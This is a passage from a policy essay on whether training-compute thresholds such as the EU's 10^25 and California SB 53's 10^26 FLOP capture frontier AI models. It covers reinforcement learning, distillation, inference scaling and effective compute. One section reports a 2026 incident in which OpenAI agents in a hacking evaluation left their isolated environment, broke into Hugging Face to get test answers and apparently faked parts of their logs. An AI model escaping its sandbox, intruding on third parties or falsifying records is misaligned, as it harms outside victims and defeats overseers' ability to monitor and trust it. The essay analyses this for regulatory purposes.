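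Since early 2026, the opposite mismatch has also appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times faster than in 2022–2025, but 机器之心 reports that capability scores did not accelerate to match.

### What reinforcement learning spends compute on

A threshold in FLOP has an advantage over loss here, because a developer can add the operations used in reinforcement learning to the total. To see what there is to add, take GRPO, a common method, applied to maths problems:

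1. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer, or a separate scoring model, called a reward model, rates it.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. The right answers then get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The optimizer makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

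At the usual rates of 2 operations per parameter for writing a token and 6 for learning from one,

compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens written + 6 × parameters × tokens learned from

Writing the answers takes a quarter of the compute if the model learns from every one. But when all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers often discard such groups. If they discard three-quarters of the tokens, writing takes 57% of the compute.

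The European guidelines count both terms, including the discarded answers, but not the training of reward models. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI objected that compute metrics omit reward models, even though labs may generate millions of answers to build one and the quality of its scores determines what the main model learns.

The choice of method can also change the count. PPO, an older method, trains a second network called the critic to predict scores, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. A critic as large as the model would roughly double the compute for updates. The guidelines appear to exclude the critic as an auxiliary model. If they do, a developer using PPO with a critic of that size would report only about half of the update compute.

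Estimating these operations from outside is harder than in pretraining. During generation, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so it often spends much of its time waiting for data. Multiplying chip-hours by a typical pretraining speed will then overstate the FLOP.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is difficult to estimate from published figures, as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, illustrate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 chip-hours for the model's reinforcement learning and puts this at 3.75% of pretraining. Epoch AI put it at a fifth. According to *How to update if pre training is dead*, a later version of R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.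 To perform a fifth of that in 100,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to sustain about 1,850 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so this is over 90% of the chip's 8-bit peak. At the 400 trillion per second that Meta achieved, the run would come to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of pretraining, so the lower estimate is much more plausible.

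Whichever figure is right, the effect was large. Epoch AI notes that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute may not stay this small. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Epoch AI estimated that it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that pace, a stage that takes 4% of pretraining compute would overtake pretraining within about seven months. Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pretraining compute depended on the other stages using little.

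### How the returns scale

In pretraining, loss falls along a power law over many orders of magnitude. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, Cmid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts out solving 20% of the problems, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 1. At Cmid it solves 40%. With ten times as much compute it solves 56%, and with a hundred times as much it solves only 59.6%.

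A FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore has no fixed equivalent in pretraining FLOPs. A little extra compute improves the model greatly early on the curve, but near the ceiling a developer could add enough to cross a legal threshold while barely improving the model.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours comparing methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and found that some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The European rules count every operation equally, regardless of precision, so this gain would not appear in the compute total.

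Good recipes followed predictable curves. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely matched its results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 chip-hours held up to 45,000. These forecasts reached only two to three times the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found forecasts reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning, where training is noisier.

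Results from small models can also predict how larger ones will learn. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted curves to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used the curves to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, though for the same compute the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because it could take more training steps. Developers can use such curves to plan a run, but a legislator who wants to know how much reinforcement learning produces a given capability would need one for every recipe in use.

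### Whether the batch-size rules carry over

The rules for batch size keep the same form in reinforcement learning, but their constants have to be measured again. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, using batches of 64 to 4,096 problems with eight answers per problem. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The model learned about the same amount per answer at every batch size up to 1,024 problems, but less at 2,048 and 4,096.

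The learning rate had a large effect. Doubling the batch size without changing the rate meant the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score.

Their measurements also allow a rough check on the gradient noise scale. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 problems per batch shortened the typical gradient to 0.823 of its previous length. If gradients were pure noise, the figure would be 0.707. Under the 2018 formula for the length of a noisy gradient, the 0.823 ratio implies a noise scale of about 3,700 problems, or 30,000 answers. This estimate is only approximate because the runs had different learning rates, but it is close to the batch sizes at which learning per answer changed, so the noise scale would have been a reasonable guide for this task.

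A measurement from one task would not have been a guide to other tasks. The 2018 measurements ranged from about 1,000 frames for some Atari games to 24 million for Dota 2. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that noise scales in simulated control differed between tasks and were higher when each attempt lasted longer. Li and colleagues warn that changing the model, data, reward or training stage requires a new test.

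Khatri and colleagues list batch size among the choices that can change the maximum performance a reinforcement learning run can reach. The 2018 trade-off formula does not allow for this, because it assumes that a run with a poor batch size still reaches the same loss, but less efficiently. Dividing a run's FLOP by a correction factor cannot make two runs comparable if one of them can never reach the other's performance.

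Larger batches use chips more efficiently during generation. On fixed hardware, Li and colleagues produced answers up to 2.29 times faster with a batch four times larger. A given number of answers then takes the same FLOP but fewer chip-hours, so an outsider estimating FLOP from chip-hours would also need to know the batch size.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend.

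Neither model's total compute is known precisely. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If each GPU ran at the speed Meta achieved, the total would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's explanation is that new methods for training reasoning models made post-training a better use of compute. It estimates that a developer using these methods can cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because scaling them up to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and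 time than OpenAI had under competitive pressure.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Once post-training compute makes up a large share of the budget, tripling it nearly triples the total. Still, a threshold between the two models' totals would have applied to GPT-4.5 and exempted the newer model, which outperformed it on many useful tasks.

### Whose compute a distilled model uses

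In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, either its written answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible token. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth.

The student's training, the teacher's outputs and the teacher's own training all take compute. The published figures for R1 show how much the total depends on which of these are counted. Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then has R1 write 20 billion tokens of private worked answers for the student to learn from. The figure for R1's reinforcement learning assumes it was similar to R1-Zero's.

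| Use of compute | FLOP | Counted under the European guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 9.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| R1 writes the answers | 1.5 × 10^21 | Yes |
| The student learns from them | 3.6 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Pretraining R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Reinforcement learning for R1 | 1.4 × 10^23 | No |
| **Counted total** | **9.1 × 10^23** | |
| **Total including the teacher** | **4.4 × 10^24** | |

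The full total is almost five times the counted total. Distillation itself adds less than 1% to the student's compute. If the developer had started from another company's model, that addition would be far below the Commission's threshold for a significant modification, which is one-third of the original model's compute.

Using probabilities takes more compute. If R1 supplied them for all 5 trillion of the student's pretraining tokens, running R1 would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 41% as much as the pretraining itself.

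If a teacher's training compute counted toward its students' totals, every student of the largest Llama 3 model would have at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the European threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone and too weak to be a concern. A regulator would also count the same training ten times if one teacher had ten students. The Commission's rule avoids these problems, but it treats a student of the best model in the world like any other model of its size. Asking developers to name the teacher would give a regulator some warning without changing the compute total.

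### Compute spent after training

Inference means running a trained model. A developer or user can use more compute for inference by letting the model reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and choosing the best, without adding to training compute. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that scaling up inference could "break this entire approach" of thresholds based on training.

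Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, though its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25.

Using ten thousand times as much inference compute is affordable for a few tasks at a time. A model of R1's size needs about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Ten thousand times that is 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take one H100 about five hours at Meta's training speed and cost $17 at September 2026 prices. Generation is usually slower than training, so the real cost would be higher. A million such tasks would take more than twice the compute of R1's pretraining. Someone with one dangerous question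 could therefore afford the extra inference more easily than a company could offer it to all its customers.

In Ord's view, the main limit is that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, beyond which extra compute doesn't help. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. Researchers need considerable time to raise the plateau, but Ord already saw this limit receding, since OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

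Later, indirect evidence suggests that the plateaus have kept rising. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on their model's reasoning during training from about 12,000 tokens to about 32,000, and their forecasts still held. Ivanov found that scores rise at a fixed pretraining loss, which means that developers keep getting more out of equally good base models. However, this finding doesn't separate longer reasoning from better post-training, and neither result shows what 10,000 times the usual inference would do for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Settling that would require running one base model at many levels of inference, with both older and newer post-training. Until then, Ord's example is better treated as a possible gap in the law than as a measured one.

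Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, for example 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. The lower threshold would cover R1. Ord concedes that two thresholds would be more complicated and less clear-cut than one, since a regulator would have to decide which post-training qualifies a model for the lower one. Reasoning training has also become common enough that the lower threshold might apply to most new models that exceed it. Counting inference directly would be harder still, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

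*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the European AI Act, the revoked US executive order and a non-statutory British code, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison leaves out the California and New York laws, which also define frontier models by training compute. European regulators can still take inference into account, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and developers in scope have to evaluate what their models can do.

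Ansari also assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a state running its own models. Monitoring individual queries raises greater privacy concerns than recording a few large training runs, and it misses people who run models on their own machines.

### Large budgets are still visible

Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute still matters, even though these methods have changed where it is used. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the biggest spenders, and it argues for using compute as a first filter for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler.

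Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute budget for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably larger than that behind GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At September 2026 rental prices, $10 billion would buy about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 400 times the European threshold, although much of the money presumably went on serving customers.

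The reply works best when applied to whole companies. A company's total compute includes experiments, reward models, teacher models and synthetic data, however the company divides them among its models, and Epoch AI lists regulating whole organizations as one option. Current thresholds apply to individual models and leave out much of that compute. Even a full count of a company's own compute would miss a small developer who distils a model that someone else trained.

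## California's line at 10^26 operations and the frontier models below it

California's threshold began as an interim federal one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government, and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order gave no reason for either number. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, was trained with about half of 10^26 FLOP, so the general federal threshold was just above the frontier at the time, whereas the European one was below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a definition.

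State Senator Scott Wiener used the same number in a bill, *SB 1047* (California Legislature, 2024). The April version also covered any model likely to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have kept the capability standard fixed as training methods improved. But developers would have had to know how well a 2024 model trained with that much compute performed, and there was no public model that large to compare with.

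Lawmakers later dropped the benchmark clause from *SB 1047* and required that the compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the $2 per chip-hour that Clark assumed in early 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $139 million in 16-bit arithmetic but only $69 million in 8-bit. The cost test would therefore have made coverage depend on numerical precision, which does not affect a count of operations.

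SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing clusters to assess whether a customer using enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so. These assessments could have given the state evidence of large training runs from someone other than the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the later California and New York laws put duties only on model developers.

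Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned in his veto message that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Additional test | Outcome |
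|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, April 2024 | 10^26, or similar expected performance | None | Amended |
| SB 1047, as passed | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | In force since January 2026 |

### What SB 53 covers

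California's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer who pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, both of which the European guidelines address. It also leaves unclear whether a company becomes a frontier developer by slightly modifying someone else's model that already exceeds the threshold.

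Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Only large developers face the law's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as applying to only a handful of companies.

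Lawmakers added the revenue test late. According to a July 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the test, then set at $100 million, was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Lawmakers then raised it to $500 million, excluded all models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a large developer, according to a September Assembly analysis.

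Updating the definitions now takes new legislation, preceded by an annual review. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria match two of the four tests for an anchor: whether developers can predict compute and whether outsiders can check it. The law's stated aim for the definition of a frontier model is to cover models at the frontier.

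New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Such a clause can cover distilled models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

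### Frontier models under 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took "considerably less", and outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that Sam McCandlish, who wrote the 2018 noise-scale paper with Kaplan and Amodei, clarified on social media that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

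Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Better batch sizes can't be a large part of that progress, because a developer who already trains at or below the critical batch size can at most halve the compute by using smaller batches.

The disclosure is a serious problem for California's definition. SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so it requires neither for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable the model is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded the threshold, which is possible because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models.

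Earlier evidence suggested that leading models could be below the threshold. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (statement recorded by Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved, $40 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but almost two years later most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

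Anthropic did not give a total for each model or explain how it counted. The following choices could all change a total:

- **Synthetic data.** A count could include or leave out the compute used to write training examples, including the ones Anthropic discarded.
- **Teacher models.** If a larger Claude model helped to train a smaller one, the larger model's training might not appear in the smaller one's total.
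- **Earlier versions.** A developer can build a new model by continuing to train an old one. SB 53 counts the original run, but a company's own figures might start from the later checkpoint.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the missing totals. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, were above it. Nesov had previously put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the new guess is right, that estimate was at least three times too high and wrongly placed the models above California's threshold.

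SB 53 doesn't require developers to file a compute total, or to show their calculations if they find their models are below 10^26 operations, so the state is in a similar position to other outsiders. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition, model-by-model figures from Anthropic would be among the most useful evidence. Without them, the department can tell that 10^26 misses some frontier models but not how far the threshold would have to drop to include them.

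backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because less compute is easier to hide. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. These are guesses about one company's models. But even on Nesov's more reassuring numbers, a developer could now match a recent frontier model with compute right at California's threshold, and further efficiency gains would bring it below.

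### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

A break-in disclosed in July 2026 publicly tested SB 53's incident rules. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an isolated environment, with some safety filters turned off. The agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

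A state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was referring to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Category of incident | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
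|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

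The dispute is about the last category, the only one that doesn't require actual harm. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and think it arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke deception or an attack on another company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

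They think the other conditions are harder to meet. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to complete the task. Mission Local reports that METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthened the evidence of deception. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was small and nobody was injured. The law requires a report only if that condition is met, but a regulator would often need the report to find out whether it was.

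The definition of an incident is enough to explain why OpenAI had no clear duty to report. Neither KQED's explanation nor Arnold and Llerena's depends on how much compute the models took. But the compute threshold could have been a separate obstacle, since the duty applies only to frontier models. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a newer OpenAI model isn't necessarily above 10^26 operations. If the models in the test were below that threshold, the law would not have covered the incident even if people had died. If they were above it, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report because of the definition of an incident, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed that.

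At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took this to mean the severity of incidents. If the remark was about compute, it conflicts with outside estimates, which by April 2025 put two models above 10^26 FLOP. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

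Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That standard is easier to meet than three of SB 53's four categories, but SB 1047 had the same compute threshold and also a $100 million cost test. Wiener's claim therefore depends partly on training figures that OpenAI hasn't published.

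Most of the proposed remedies concern incidents and timing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and security failures, even when no harm has occurred.

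The state's own proposals came in November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with recommendations from experts whom Newsom had convened through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies. If lawmakers apply those standards to literally all AI companies, no compute threshold will be needed to decide which companies are covered.

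### The proposal to use 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026, that it would burden smaller firms and favour companies that could more easily absorb the costs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so it could cover developers of much less capable systems.

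Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which undermined the comparison because 10^25 is more than a tenth of that compute. Other companies' leading models may be much larger, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But a threshold set at a tenth of the largest runs' compute would exempt some of the models that Anthropic says advanced the frontier.

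Whether the proposal burdens small firms depends mostly on how it defines a large developer. Under California's revenue test, a company with less than $500 million in annual revenue would be exempt from the duties on large developers, however much compute it used. Sacks's objection would then apply only to indirect effects, such as a startup taking on those duties when a large company buys it. The objection is much stronger without a revenue test, because a well-funded startup can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $23 million in chip rental at September 2026 prices.

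At those prices, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 5% of it on chip rental for a 10^25 FLOP run and about 46% for a 10^26 FLOP run. Few small companies can afford the larger run, so the 10^26 threshold already selects mainly for large developers. Lowering it to 10^25 would remove that effect, and coverage would depend on the revenue test in most cases.

Smaller projects such as Covenant-72B, Trinity Large and DeepSeek's R1 each took less than half the compute needed to reach even the lower threshold. The largest Llama 3 model would exceed it, but Meta is a large firm. These examples suggest that Sacks's concern applies to a middle group of companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a single run but have too little revenue to support a compliance department. Kumar and Manning expect 84 more models above 10^25 than above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which implies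 that this group could grow, though their forecasts don't divide the models by developers' revenue.

The burden also depends on the duties a law imposes. Arnold and Llerena describe reporting requirements in existing state laws as light touch, which makes it easier to justify applying them widely. Annual audits or government approval before release would cost more, and these costs aren't proportional to a company's size. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, similarly warned that the stricter rules OpenAI requested could hinder its competitors.

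A lower threshold would also work only temporarily. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of progress. Anthropic gave no totals, so it is unclear how many of its current models would be above 10^25, though the cost it gave for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, suggests that model would be.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

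A law could avoid some of these problems by covering all capable models from any company above a certain size. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

The main argument for such a trigger is that a leading company's most worrying model may not be its largest. OpenAI improved GPT-5 with reinforcement learning instead of more pretraining, and the Hugging Face breach involved a model that the public could not yet use. A rule that applied to the whole company would cover both models, as well as the experiments and teacher models that a single model's compute total leaves out. It would also be simpler to verify, because companies already have accountants and auditors for their revenue, whereas the European guidelines accept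 compute estimates that are off by 30%.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A research company with billions in investment and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and stay below SB 53's $500 million limit, while a supermarket chain with far more revenue may never train a general-purpose model. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company may not count as large until the year after it passes the limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, concluded that general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics are mostly undesirable. Among measures of cost, it preferred compute, combined with other measures for most purposes.

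Spending on AI research and development would be a better trigger than revenue. It would include a well-funded company without customers and leave out a supermarket with high revenue but little AI research. It would also track the total compute behind a company's models more closely than any single training run does. But companies would have an incentive to classify this spending as something else, and a regulator would need rules on which staff, chips and data count, much as it now needs rules on which operations count.

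Any trigger based on a developer's size would still miss a small developer who distils or fine-tunes a large company's model, and a low compute threshold might miss it too. A combined rule could apply safety duties to every capable model from the biggest developers and use compute to identify large runs by everyone else. Anthropic's proposal instead covers only models that pass both the size and compute tests, so a small company with a very large run would be exempt. SB 53 handles that case better because its reporting duties apply to any developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue, although only large developers can be fined for ignoring them.

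## Proposals to limit effective compute or pretraining loss

A regulator could also keep regulating individual models but change the unit of measurement. One candidate is effective compute, the amount of compute that an older reference recipe would need to match a new model. AI companies adopted it early, in their own safety policies. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a more direct measure.

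### A worked example of effective compute

Suppose a developer trained several small models with its 2024 recipe and fitted this curve to their losses:

loss = 1.5 + 0.5 × (10^24 / compute)^0.15

The developer's largest 2024 model used 10^24 FLOP and had a loss of 2.0. In 2026 the developer trains a model with a better recipe and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its loss is 1.854. According to the curve, the old recipe would have needed 10^25 FLOP to reach that loss. The new model's effective compute is therefore 10^25 FLOP, ten times that of the 2024 model, although its raw compute is only three times as large. The new recipe is 3.3 times as efficient as the old one.

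A small error in the loss has a moderate effect. If the true loss were 0.01 lower, effective compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator without the developer's old curve would face much more uncertainty, because it would have to multiply raw compute by a published rate of algorithmic progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which uses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, puts that rate at about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and data set. The benchmark-based estimate by Ho and colleagues was sixfold a year. For a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date, the lower rate gives 7.7 × 10^25 effective FLOP and the higher one 1.1 × 10^27. A limit of 10^26 effective FLOP would therefore exempt the model at the lower rate, while the higher rate would put it at about ten times the limit.

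### Multiples of effective compute in company policies

Three companies used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 to test after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough, and Google DeepMind aimed in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase.

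This use of effective compute was less demanding than a legal threshold would be. Each company only had to compare its new models with its own earlier ones, so it could choose the reference recipe and the test data itself.

The table shows how often each multiple would trigger new tests if training compute grew fourfold a year. The last column covers the case in which algorithmic progress has doubled in speed, from a threefold yearly gain to a ninefold one.

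| Policy | Increase that triggers tests | Interval if efficiency grows threefold a year | Interval if it grows ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 6.7 months | 4.6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 8.7 months | 6.0 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test their models every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. At the growth rates in the table, three months would always pass before effective compute rose by the required multiple, so the three-month schedule would have triggered most of the tests.

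The companies later moved away from the simple multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but applied it to automated tests in risky domains, and added a trigger for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind promised to evaluate its most powerful models regularly but didn't specify a multiple. In April 2025 OpenAI instead listed occasions for testing, including the planned release of any frontier model and substantial advances in agents, even those for internal use. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite relies on periodic risk reports.

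Post-training was probably the main reason for these changes. A multiple calculated from pretraining loss would have barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, even though o3 was much more capable. Testing every major release avoids that problem and doesn't require anyone to estimate what an outdated recipe would have achieved.

### Effective compute as a legal standard

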